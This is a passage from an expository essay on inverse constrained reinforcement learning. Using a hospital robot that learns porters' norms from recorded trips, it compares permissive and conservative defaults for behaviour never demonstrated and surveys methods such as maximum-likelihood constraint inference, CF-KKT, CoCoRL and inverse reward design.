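Even with the true map, the planner clipped some corners. Zhang and colleagues describe CF-KKT and ICSDICE as comparable at reaching the goal. From 20 starting points in the Wide maze, CF-KKT reached it 17.7 times on average and ICSDICE 18.3 times. In Zigzag, CF-KKT averaged 18.7 and ICSDICE 17.3.

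In the five robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by between 35% and 97% compared with ICSDICE, but a walking robot with a speed limit still broke it on 74 of every 1,000 steps. The tasks also suit the method, because in two of them the robot earns reward for the same forward speed that the constraint limits, so almost any attempt to earn more runs into the constraint.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the constraint network with each half of the method alone. With only the KKT conditions on expert steps, the network ranked a forbidden state above an allowed one 56% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing, and it was too permissive in four of the five tasks. With only the altered versions, the ranking was right 78% of the time, but the network rejected every step in the test data, and robots that followed it achieved very little. The full method ranked correctly 75% of the time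 and came much closer to allowing the right share of steps. Expert steps alone are evidently not enough to locate the forbidden region, and training only on examples of violations does not teach the network to allow anything.

### When the assumptions fail

This inference depends on comparing rewards, so a learner that is wrong about the reward can also get the norm wrong. For example, a learner that did not know the quiet ward had a slow, heavy door would wrongly take the porters' detour as proof of a norm.

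Learning the reward from the same recordings does not solve this problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when a constraint is binding, one can raise the reward for the forbidden action without changing what the expert should do. The porters' detours are equally consistent with the route through the ward saving two minutes or an hour.

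Zhang and colleagues tested a milder case, in which a neural network approximates the true reward. In a task with a four-legged robot, violations rose from 15 per 1,000 steps to 89. Predicting the reward accurately was not enough because the KKT conditions use its slope, which is how the reward changes when the expert acts slightly differently. When they also trained the network to match the true slopes, violations fell to 67. In the task with the running robot, the same training brought violations back to about the level achieved with the true reward. Computing the true slopes requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment does not show that the method works without it.

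Experts may also fall short of the best permitted behaviour. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that its method would then find some other constraint under which the flawed behaviour is optimal. If porters linger at a coffee machine, such a method would look for a rule that makes lingering optimal. Zhang and colleagues found a similar error when they specified the form of the constraint and used a simpler version of their method to estimate only the position of a boundary. The true boundary was at −3.0. The estimate was −2.98 for one robot but −2.05 for another, whose demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well, so the rule learned from the second robot forbade a strip of permitted ground.

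Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect experts by setting a tolerance, δ, on the total the expert tries to minimize, such as travel time. If a demonstration's total may exceed that of the best permitted route by up to a fraction δ, only routes with totals below the demonstration's divided by 1 + δ count as proven forbidden. For the porters' six-minute detour and a δ of 0.2, the cut-off is five minutes, so the four-minute route through the ward still counts. With a δ of 0.5, the cut-off is four minutes, so that route no longer does. As an alternative, they treat routes just under the demonstration's total as probably forbidden, with more confidence the lower the route's total. They used this alternative on human driving in a simulator, where the learned map was less accurate than in their other experiments.

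Finally, the expert may have had another reason for the detour. If the trolley is too wide for the ward's far door, and the learner's floor plan does not include the door's width, the learner will mistake a physical limit for a norm. Even when a norm is the reason, the learner may misjudge its extent. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover the states from which failure has become unavoidable, a larger set than the failures themselves. For example, a porter avoids rolling a heavy trolley quickly towards the ward's doors because it can't stop in time. A robot that learned the porter's limit would be slower than necessary if its brakes were better than the trolley's, and might fail to stop in time if they were worse.

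### Norms whose trigger never occurred

The two emergencies in the hospital's recordings show how much more we can infer if we assume the expert is optimal. Suppose each porter would have saved 20 seconds by carrying on past the team, with no risk of a collision. If the porters are strictly optimal, either trip alone proves that carrying on is forbidden, whereas with q at 0.3 the two trips together still left the norm unlikely.

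For the isolation signs, the recordings contain nothing to compare. Suppose there is a lamp over the entrance to C. The state includes whether the lamp is lit, so the grid needs two copies of each square, one with the lamp off and one with it on. All 200 trips take place with the lamp off. With the lamp on, each of the nine squares could be forbidden or allowed, and all 2⁹ = 512 combinations fit the recordings equally well.

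Generating alternatives does not help, because they change only what the porter does, such as turning the trolley left instead of right. A nurse controls the lamp, so no movement of the trolley can switch it on. Zhang and colleagues also start their altered versions from recorded states and run them through a model trained only on recorded steps. They list the model's reliability away from the demonstrations as a limitation, and here the model would have no examples of a lit lamp.

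Describing the norm by a feature instead of a place doesn't help recover it either. Chou and colleagues recovered a robot's slope limit exactly from a single route over hilly ground, because the routes it would otherwise have preferred crossed steeper slopes. In the porters' recordings, the lamp is off on the route they took and on every route they rejected, so comparing the routes can't reveal a norm that depends on the lamp.

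The engineers could simulate the lit lamp and calculate that going through the door would save time, but they would still need to know what a porter does there when the lamp is on. Yue and colleagues' theory takes the expert's policy as given in every state it covers, and their exploring learner observes the expert's preferred action in every state it visits. For a lit door, a porter would have to be there to show that action.

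## The case for treating what was never shown as allowed

Under the permissive default, a robot that has never seen a porter at a lit door drives through it. This looks like a poor rule for hospitals, but forbidding everything the expert did not do also has a serious problem. That rule fits any set of recordings perfectly, whatever norms the expert followed, so its fit gives no reason to believe it.

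In the small grid of nine squares, porters went from D to F through A, B and C. The rule that forbids every unvisited square correctly forbids E, but it also forbids G, H and I, though the porters' choices give no evidence about those three. A robot that has to carry medicine from G to I would break the rule just by starting at G. A learner needs some preference for fewer constraints if it is to do more than repeat old trips.

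### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this preference into a procedure that several later methods build on. They point out that if any set of state-action pairs could be forbidden, the best fit would always forbid every pair missing from the demonstrations. To avoid this, they add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit too little.

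They start with a maximum-entropy model of the expert, which favours trips with higher rewards but is otherwise as random as possible:

P(ξ | C) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C)

Here ξ is a trip, R(ξ) is its total reward, and C is the set of forbidden things. Any trip that includes something in C has probability zero. Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR) over all the trips that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how closely the expert follows the reward. At zero the expert chooses among the allowed trips at random, and at very high values almost always takes the best one.

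Suppose β is 1, each minute costs a porter one unit of reward, and only three trips are possible. The model then gives these probabilities:

| Trip | Minutes | No constraint | Ward forbidden | Ward and linen store forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the quiet ward | 4 | 87.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Around the ward | 6 | 11.8% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Around the ward, with a look into the linen store | 9 | 0.6% | 4.7% | 0% |

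In each round, the method tests bans on single states, actions or features, and adds the one that most raises the likelihood of the recordings, as long as no recorded trip breaks it. This is always the ban that rules out the trips with the highest total probability under the current model. Here it is the ban on the ward, which makes each recorded trip about eight times as probable.

Forbidding the linen store, which comes next, raises the probability of each recorded trip only from 95.3% to 100%, but over 200 trips this makes the recordings about 16,600 times as probable. Choosing rules by likelihood alone would therefore mean forbidding the store, even though porters had no reason to go in. It would also mean forbidding every other place they could have visited but didn't, because the model gives every possible trip some probability.

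The stopping rule prevents this. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's predictions are from the recorded trips. They stop adding constraints when the next one would reduce the divergence by no more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1 in their main experiments. The reduction equals the average rise in the log probability of a recorded trip. With natural logarithms, this is 2.08 for the ward and 0.05 for the store, so the method forbids the ward and then stops. If a norm applies on every trip, the method adds it only when the model predicts that more than 9.5% of trips will break it.

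Adding constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the constraints chosen this way always rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

### What the method found and missed

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid, where an agent moved one square at a time in any of eight directions. It started in the bottom-left corner and had to reach the bottom-right corner by a short path. Some squares had a green or blue feature. The true constraints included bans on a feature, certain moves and certain squares, and the learner saw 100 demonstrations.

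The inferred constraints were all real, but they left out a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move, so the model predicted its absence from the demonstrations even without a ban. The omission is harmless for this task, but if the same agent had to go from the bottom-right corner to the top left, the forbidden move would be the most useful one available.

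They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging each result over ten sets of demonstrations. The learner inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the recordings closely even though many of its constraints were wrong. This is good evidence that a learner should have some preference for fewer constraints, since a close fit did not keep it from inferring false ones.

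A second experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares one foot wide and learned the reward from earlier walks across it when it was empty. The method detected the obstacle and marked enough of its squares as forbidden to make a path through the others unlikely, but it also marked three squares outside the obstacle. Real walkers don't choose paths exactly as the model predicts, and the threshold of 0.1 was too low to prevent all the errors this caused.

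### Small constraints in neural networks

Checking every state and action separately is impractical when a robot's position and speed vary continuously. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) replace the list of forbidden things with a neural network, ζ, that gives each pair of state and action a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean allowed. Training follows the basic ICRL loop, except that the learner adjusts the network instead of marking places as off limits. It raises the values for the expert's trips and lowers them for the trips of its own best policy. The learner finds little more to forbid once the two kinds of trip look alike.

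To keep the constraint small, they add a term to the quantity that training maximizes:

−δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

The sum runs over the trips τ of both the expert and the learner, and ζ(τ) is the product of the network's values along a trip. The constant δ sets the strength of the penalty. Treating a trip as less than fully allowed lowers the network's score, so the network should do this only where it helps to explain the expert's trips.

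Anwar and colleagues' best evidence for small constraints comes from transferring them to other robots. They trained a simulated four-legged robot in a world where it must not go back past a certain line. Their method and an alternative adapted from imitation learning both matched the expert. They then gave the learned constraints to a simple point-shaped robot with a different goal, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the robots that used their method's constraint performed as well as an expert. Robots that used the alternative constraint committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint. They conclude that the alternative constraint forbade too much, a problem that had not shown up in the original task.

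This experiment compares whole methods, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from everything else that differs between them. Anwar and colleagues also switched off two features of their own method that speed up and stabilize training, but they left the penalty in place.

*How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) applied the approach to recordings of highway traffic. A planner proposes the best manoeuvre under the current constraint, and the learner marks an action as forbidden only if the planner chose it and it looks unlike anything in the human data. An unusual manoeuvre therefore stays unmarked if the planner never chooses it. A planner using the learned constraints kept collisions and departures from the road below 1%.

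### Newer methods

Papers from 2026 differ on whether to keep this preference. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* keeps both the one-at-a-time search and the threshold. In 50 simulated runs with two types of expert, its method found 95.5% of the forbidden squares on average, and 87% of the squares it marked really were forbidden. The wrongly marked squares it illustrates are ones that neither expert had visited. A higher threshold reduces such mistakes but makes the learner miss real barriers.

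CF-KKT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does not penalize the size of the constraint. Part of its training works against a permissive reading by penalizing the network for rating the expert's steps as far inside the limit. For a porter who drives at 1.5 metres per second under a limit of 2, a term like this would tend to place the limit too close to 1.5. The method still depends on positive evidence, since it looks for something the expert gave up.

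*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) does not assume that what was never shown is allowed. It gives higher estimated values to actions that experts demonstrated and, on average, lower values to actions in undemonstrated states. A robot trained this way would tend to avoid unfamiliar situations even where no expert had passed up a reward. If it entered one anyway, the method is meant to help it find actions that lead back to safety.

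### The argument from natural liberty

Gaus and Nichols (2017) make a broader philosophical argument for the permissive default in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*. They defend a principle of natural liberty, which allows whatever no rule forbids, and argue that it suits societies that constantly meet new situations. Nobody can write permissions in advance for tools, trades and ways of living that do not exist yet. If every new act needed permission first, the rules would always lag behind, and people would lose the chance to find out which acts were useful.

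A hospital also changes a little, such as when builders close a corridor or a department moves to another floor. If the robot treated whatever it was never shown as forbidden, it would stop at each change until someone recorded a porter dealing with it.

The philosopher Rainer Forst objects to starting from a general presumption of liberty. In his view, people are owed reasons for acts that affect them, and the absence of a rule isn't such a reason. Driving through an empty corridor hardly needs justification, but carrying an infection out of a patient's room does, even if nobody has thought to prohibit it.

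Defenders of natural liberty can reply that in a large society almost every act affects somebody. Opening a shop takes customers from other shops, and a new medicine replaces an older one. If each of these acts needed a justification that everyone affected could accept, almost everything would be prohibited. It is more workable to require reasons from people who propose rules that restrict others. This is a good reply for shops and new medicines, where people can see the effects and make a rule afterwards. It is weaker when the first mistake does serious harm and the person harmed had no say.

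The argument has a bigger problem when it is applied to a machine that learns from demonstrations. Natural liberty concerns acts that a society's rules don't cover. The hospital does have a rule about lit lamps, which every nurse and porter knows, but the recordings don't show it. A robot that drives through the door when the lamp is lit is therefore breaking an existing rule that it failed to learn. The argument would justify the permissive default only if the robot had good reason to think it already knew nearly all the rules that mattered.

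### The lamp that never enters the calculation

Suppose the engineers run Scobee and Sastry's method on the 200 trips and include "entering a door under a lit lamp" among the features it may forbid. The lamp is off in every recorded situation, so no trip that is possible under the model in those situations has this feature. Forbidding it removes no trips, so Z(C) stays the same and the likelihood of the recordings does not rise. The method would therefore never add the isolation norm, even with the threshold at zero.

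For a less extreme case, take the emergency team. Scobee and Sastry's model assumes a world without chance events, so suppose that a team's presence is part of the situation in which a trip begins. With N trips and, as before, k emergencies and a chance q that an indifferent porter carries on, the average gain from adding the norm is

(k/N) × ln(1/(1 − q))

With two emergencies in 200 trips and q at 0.3, the gain is 0.0036, far below the threshold of 0.1. If the engineers recorded 30,000 trips with 300 emergencies, and the porter made way in all 300, the likelihood ratio would overwhelmingly favor a norm. But k/N would still be 1%, so the gain would remain 0.0036 and the method would leave the norm out. Emergencies would have to occur on about 28% of trips for the gain to reach the threshold.

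Scobee and Sastry sensibly average over trips so that their stopping rule doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. For rarely triggered norms, however, averaging discards the benefit of more evidence. The engineers could instead set a fixed penalty for each new constraint and compare it with the total rise in log-likelihood, which grows with every emergency. This would let them infer the emergency norm but not the isolation norm, because the total gain from 200 trips past unlit lamps is still zero.

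Liu and colleagues list both Scobee and Sastry's method and the neural version among those designed for demonstrations that cover the whole environment, and recordings that never include a lit lamp don't. The neural version applies its penalty only to trips by the expert or the learner, so if no lamp is lit during training, the penalty doesn't lead the network to treat lit doors as allowed. Whether it does so would depend on how it generalizes from unlit doors.

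### Would more varied recordings help?

The most practical reply is that the recordings are too narrow and engineers should collect more varied ones. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) show how much this can achieve in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They assume that every task in a place shares the same constraint, such as not breaking plates in a kitchen, and learn that constraint from demonstrations by experts with different goals.

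In the main test, a simulated robot had to cross a maze without passing through the walls, although it physically could. Each of the ten tasks had a different combination of starting point and goal. A constraint learned from a single task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks came close to the real maze. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* has since adopted this approach.

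This reply is convincing for squares that porters never needed to visit, since a single errand from G to I would show whether H is allowed. But recovering a constraint everywhere is far more demanding. Kim and colleagues show that exact recovery can require as many distinct expert policies, each limited by the constraint, as there are pairs of states and actions. In the nine-square grid with four moves, that is 36 policies, or 72 when each square also has a version with the lamp lit.

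They consider this goal too strict for most purposes and offer a weaker guarantee. Given enough tasks drawn at random, the learner will do nearly as well as the experts on average over tasks of the same kind. But a learner can meet this guarantee while ignoring a rare norm. If a lit lamp matters on one task in a thousand, a robot that ignores every lamp still behaves correctly on the other 999.

Sending the porter on different errands won't turn the lamp on either. The engineers would need recordings from days when a patient had an infection, or they could ask a nurse to switch the lamp on and have a porter make the trip. If avoiding the lit door adds two minutes and β is 1, each trip on which the porter goes around contributes 2.13 to the total gain. Adding nine of these trips to the original 200 would leave the average just below the threshold, and adding ten would take it above. Variety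 therefore works if someone already suspects that lamps matter and arranges the right trips. A robot that assumes lit doors are allowed has no reason of its own to request those trips.

### Would stronger priors help?

Defenders can also reply that the learner should start with better beliefs. Scobee and Sastry treat every candidate set of constraints as equally probable before seeing any demonstrations, but they suggest that engineers could restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints. A hospital's library, for example, would surely include rules about warning lamps.

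The preference for few constraints is also easier to check when it is stated as a prior. Over 200 trips, a threshold of 0.1 for the average gain means that a constraint must make the recordings about 485 million times as probable. A learner that needs this much evidence to consider a norm as likely as not must have started with odds of about 485 million to one against it. No one who had worked in a hospital would give a rule on infection such low odds. But Scobee and Sastry chose the threshold to balance a good fit against false constraints, not to express such a belief, and their experiment with walkers suggests that a much lower value would have produced more false constraints. The threshold compensates for an imperfect model of how people choose routes, which has little to do with how common norms are.

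A strong prior would give the right result at the lit door. If the engineers start with a probability of 0.9 that a lit warning lamp means no entry, the recordings leave it at 0.9 because their likelihood ratio is 1, so the robot can stop. But it would then be stopping for something the demonstrations never showed to be forbidden, which abandons the permissive default where it matters most. The engineers would also still have to find out from another source which norms deserve a strong prior.

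## The case for treating what was never shown as forbidden

Under the conservative default, the robot stops at the lit door because no porter in the recordings went through one. The robot needs no prior belief about warning lamps, and nobody has to guess in advance which rare situations matter. If the porters follow the hospital's norms, whatever they did on those 200 trips is acceptable, but the robot has no such evidence about anything else.

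This default also works when the robot is wrong about the reward, because a robot that does only what porters do doesn't need to explain their detour. The detour is acceptable whether they took it because of a rule, a heavy door or the view.

### Building a safe set from demonstrations

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a theorem and an algorithm called CoCoRL in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. CoCoRL learns from demonstrators who may have different goals, unknown to the learner, but who all keep within the same hidden limits. It describes each demonstrator's policy by its average total for each feature in a list.

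Suppose the features are minutes per trip in the visitors' corridor and minutes per trip near the operating theatres. One porter averages four minutes in the corridor and none near the theatres, while another averages none in the corridor and two near the theatres. A robot that copies each porter on half of its trips averages two minutes in the corridor and one near the theatres. If the hospital limits some weighted sum of these times and both porters are within the limit, the robot is too, because its weighted sum is halfway between theirs.

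The same reasoning works for any number of demonstrators mixed in any proportions. With f(π) for the feature averages of a policy π, the safe set is

S = { π : f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ f(πᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1 }

Here π₁, π₂ and so on are the demonstrators' policies, and the λs are the proportions. The set is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Every policy in it satisfies the hidden limits, even if the demonstrators were bad at getting what they wanted.

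Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this guarantee. For any policy outside the hull, there are possible norms and rewards under which every demonstrator behaved optimally and that policy breaks a norm. For example, a robot that averages one minute in the visitors' corridor and half a minute near the theatres is outside the hull of the two porters, although it spends half as long in each place as the robot that mixes them. It could be breaking a norm because the hospital might require its porters to spend time in both places to keep an eye on things. The proof establishes only that such norms are possible, not how likely they are, so it applies equally to a lit door and a linen store.

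For the isolation signs, the hull gives the right answer. If one feature counts the lit doors a trolley enters, every porter's average is zero, so the average of every policy in the hull is zero too. But this works only if the engineers include the lamps in the features. Otherwise, driving through a lit door has the same features as driving through an unlit one, which porters did 200 times.

The theorem also requires each norm to limit a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a bed stands in the middle of a corridor, and one porter passes a metre to its left and another a metre to its right. If the only feature is the trolley's average position across the corridor, a robot that drives straight into the bed has an average halfway between the porters' averages, so it counts as safe. The engineers would need a separate feature for collisions.

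In practice, the learner has to estimate the averages from a limited number of trips, so the guarantee allows a small excess cost, ε. A robot can break a rare norm and stay within that allowance. If ignoring an emergency team has a cost of 1 and a team appears on one trip in a hundred, a robot that ignores every team adds only 0.01 to its average cost. With ten features, five porters, one norm and a γ of 0.9, the sample-size formula requires about 2.3 million trips per porter for an ε of 0.01 at 95% confidence. Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic, but 200 trips are far too few for this one to apply.

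### CoCoRL in simulation

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could enter ten of the squares. Across 100 random seeds, it consistently found safe policies, and with more demonstrations, its rewards approached the best that a safe policy could earn. Three alternatives that learned rewards or penalties from the same demonstrations did not produce safe policies.

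One reason is that a penalty can't always replace a limit. Suppose the hospital lets porters cut through the quiet ward on one trip in twenty. If the shortcut saves a porter two minutes, the penalty would have to equal exactly two minutes for the porter to take it only sometimes. With a smaller penalty the porter would always take it, and with a larger one, never. For a porter who saves ten minutes, the penalty would have to equal ten. No single penalty explains both porters' behavior, although both follow the same norm.

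The second test used a simulated car at a four-way intersection. In one version, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to go straight. In the other, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. An idealized imitator, which replayed the best of the demonstrated policies, did better than CoCoRL on the original tasks, but it did much worse at going straight and became unsafe among aggressive drivers. The imitator repeats actions whose results depend on what other drivers do, while CoCoRL keeps the results within the safe set.

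### Avoiding unfamiliar terrain

A robot can also become cautious by being unsure of its reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward includes no penalty for it. If the robot later meets lava on the way to its target and takes the reward literally, it will go straight across.

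Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training world, and nothing more. Let w* be the true weights on each type of terrain. The probability that a designer with these weights would write the reward w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp( β w* · φ̃ )

where φ̃ is how much of each terrain the robot would cross in the training world if it followed w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. There is no lava in the training world, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever the designer writes. The written reward therefore leaves the robot's beliefs about lava where they started, just as 200 trips past unlit lamps leave the odds on the isolation norm unchanged.

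The caution comes from the next step, planning, when the robot draws several possible sets of weights from its beliefs and prefers routes that do well under all of them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, this robot goes around the lava. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies the idea to recorded demonstrations, and its robot avoids any terrain whose weight is too uncertain.

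The result depends on how the planner handles risk. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes two rules. One scores an option by its worst sampled reward, and the other by its average reward minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the hospital robot samples three equally likely rewards for going through a lit door, +10, 0 and −10, and avoiding the door adds two minutes, for a reward of −2. The average for the door is zero, so a planner that ignored risk would choose it. The worst-case rule scores the door at −10, so the robot takes the detour. The variance is about 67, so the second rule scores the door at −6.7 with a multiplier of 0.1 and −0.67 with a multiplier of 0.01. The robot takes the detour in the first case and goes through the door in the second.

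The prior also matters. If the engineers' prior had included no value below −2, even the worst-case planner would have had no reason to avoid the door. With a risk-averse planner, the engineers don't need to believe that a norm about lamps is likely, but they still need to think it possible that breaking one would be serious.

### How much certainty to require

A robot that stays where safety is certain may have no route to its goal, because the guaranteed-safe region can be "tiny or disconnected", as Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*. Their method therefore lets the robot enter areas that might be unsafe, while trying to keep the risk low. It finds every constraint of a given form under which the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions, and maintains a probability distribution over those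 constraints. It then plans a route that is safe with a chosen probability, or one that minimizes the route's cost divided by its probability of being safe. If a sensor detects a violation on the way, the robot updates the distribution and plans again.

In one simulated test, a drone had to carry a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. It had only one demonstration to learn from and too little time for any route that was certain to be safe. The drone averaged 0.54 violations, compared with 9.10 for a planner that, much like the permissive default, avoided only what was certainly forbidden. The gap is large, although its method had an advantage because the constraints came from the same distribution as the drone's beliefs.

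Complete caution was also inefficient. In a maze with five obstacles of uncertain size, the drone's route used 1.28 in control effort on average. A planner that stayed in the guaranteed-safe region used 6.29, more than the 5.51 used by an optimistic planner that explored a likely dead end.

Dividing a route's travel time by the probability that the route is safe works better for drones than for hospital robots. With the lamp lit, the usual route takes six minutes and the detour eight, so the robot would go through the door whenever it estimated the probability of a norm against doing so at less than 25%. That threshold depends only on the two travel times, so it would be the same whether the patient had a cold or Ebola. The robots in these tests also had sensors that detected collisions, but the hospital robot would get no such signal after spreading an infection.

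*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, which is the desired probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. The learner estimates what share of people would judge a trip safe, represents its uncertainty with a beta distribution, and then uses a deliberately low estimate. If every share starts out equally likely and each similar demonstration counts as one favourable judgment, the low estimate at 90% confidence is 0.10 for a trip unlike any demonstration, 0.79 for a trip with nine similar ones, and 0.98 for a trip with 99.

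The actual method uses a neural network to decide how much each demonstration counts. Subramanian and colleagues tested it on five simulated robot tasks and two highway driving tasks. At 70% confidence, violation rates fell below 30% during training in every task except a pendulum-balancing one. In a task with a walking robot, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% with the same 150 demonstrations reduced both violations and rewards. With confidence fixed at 80%, more demonstrations allowed a looser constraint and higher rewards.

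The method also tests whether there are enough demonstrations. If the best policy under the learned constraint earns too little reward, the user should collect more. This test could easily give the wrong answer for a rarely triggered norm. A robot trained on 200 trips past unlit lamps would earn plenty of reward on ordinary days, so the engineers would have no reason to record more trips. The network might also count a trip through a lit door as very similar to the 200 trips through an unlit one, so its high confidence would be unjustified.

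In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros report how much reward their cautious method, SafeQIL, gives up. They recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, none with any safety violations. They then compared SafeQIL with a standard learner that ignored safety:

| Task | Safety cost, ignoring safety | Safety cost, SafeQIL | Reward, ignoring safety | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, humans |
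|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among hazards | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons with a car | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object with a car | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by between 30% and 93%, but lost at least half of the reward each time. Caution doesn't require losing that much reward, since the humans had a safety cost of zero and still earned more than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks. The robot evidently failed to learn some of what made the humans both safe and effective. Another method, VICRL, reduced the safety cost of the button task to 34.7, but its reward fell to −14.1, which Papadopoulos and Vouros count as failing the task.

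### Does the default forbid too much?

Kim and colleagues criticize CoCoRL for treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe. They argue that this forces a robot to replay what experts have already done, so it may do very badly on a new task. Geometry partly supports their criticism. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the norms, the best policy in the convex hull is always at a corner, and every corner is a demonstration. In the grid tests, CoCoRL did exactly as well as the imitator unless the environment changed. However, the car that had seen only left and right turns learned to go straight, so the method can do more than replay demonstrations.

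Kim and colleagues address this by learning one constraint from varied tasks, as in their maze experiment. Their learner considers only constraints that every expert satisfied. It trains a policy for each task and looks for the constraint that best separates these policies from the experts' across all tasks. It gives the constraint a different weight in each task, so it doesn't need one penalty that fits both porters who save two minutes and porters who save ten. Varied tasks would help CoCoRL too, because each new demonstrator can enlarge the hull. A conservative robot should therefore become less restrictive as porters run more kinds of errand, though it will still stop at lit doors as long as no porter encounters one.

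Positive-unlabelled learning instead trains a classifier on examples known to belong to a class and others that may or may not. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) treat every demonstrated state as allowed. They leave the states on higher-reward routes unlabelled, because such a route must break the constraint somewhere, but most of its states may be allowed.

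They first train a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to be a demonstrated one, and then correct for the fact that experts demonstrate only some of what is allowed:

P(allowed | s) = P(demonstrated | s) / f

Here f is the share of allowed states that the experts demonstrated. If f is 0.4 and the classifier gives a state a probability of 0.3, the state is 75% likely to be allowed, but a learner that treated every unlabelled state as forbidden would reject it.

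The correction assumes that every allowed state was equally likely to appear in the demonstrations, which is false for rare situations. Suppose the unlabelled data include an ordinary stretch of corridor during a power cut, and the classifier gives it a 1% chance of being a demonstrated state because power cuts are rare. With f at 0.4, the learner calculates only a 2.5% chance that the corridor is allowed, so it wrongly treats the corridor as forbidden.

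A second method, from Peng and Billard's (2024) *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, drops this assumption. It marks an unlabelled state as forbidden only if the state is far enough from the nearest demonstrated ones, then trains a classifier on the demonstrated and marked states. The user chooses the distance, and at zero the method would forbid nearly every state the experts didn't visit.

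In a test with ten demonstrations on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid tall cylinders, one version of the method found 99.9% of the forbidden space and broke the constraint on only 0.15% of steps. But only 42.1% of the space it marked as forbidden actually was, so the method is still quite conservative.

For norms about lamps, the result would depend on how the engineers measured distance. If they record the lamp as 0 or 1 and position in metres, a lit door is one unit from the same door unlit. A threshold of half a metre would forbid the lit door and a threshold of two metres would not, though neither number has anything to do with infections. The unlabelled states would also include lit doors only if the engineers simulated lit lamps.

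### When standing still is the violation

Both of Peng and Billard's methods deal only with states and actions to avoid, but some norms require people to act. The conservative default can't guide a robot on these norms in an unvisited state. No porter has demonstrated any action there, including doing nothing, so the default forbids every option.

Suppose none of the 200 recordings contained an emergency, and the robot now meets its first emergency team in the middle of a corridor. It can carry on, stop, or pull over to the wall. If it carries on, it passes close to running people, which no porter did in the recordings. If it stops, it blocks the team, which no porter did either. If it pulls over, it stands against a corridor wall, which porters had no reason to do on ordinary trips. If the engineers included all three behaviors as features, each was zero on every trip, so every option puts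 the robot outside the convex hull, and the default, read literally, forbids all three.

Designers usually avoid this problem by treating inaction as safe. When CoCoRL's planner found no policy in the safe set, the car stood still before the intersection, where it was in nobody's way. In the hospital corridor, standing still breaks the norm, because the team has to squeeze past the trolley or wait for it to move. A penalty on changing the environment could easily favour the same mistake, since a stationary trolley changes very little.

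There is also little time to decide. If the team is 20 metres away and running at four metres per second, it arrives in five seconds. If the trolley needs three seconds to reach the wall, the robot has two seconds to notice the team and choose. Slowing down until the situation is clearer, which is sensible at a lit door, would use up the time the robot needs to comply.

Heading back towards familiar states, as SafeQIL does, doesn't solve this. The familiar states are corridors with no team in them, and the robot can't remove the team. If it judged familiarity by position alone, it would head for the middle of the corridor, where porters usually push their trolleys.

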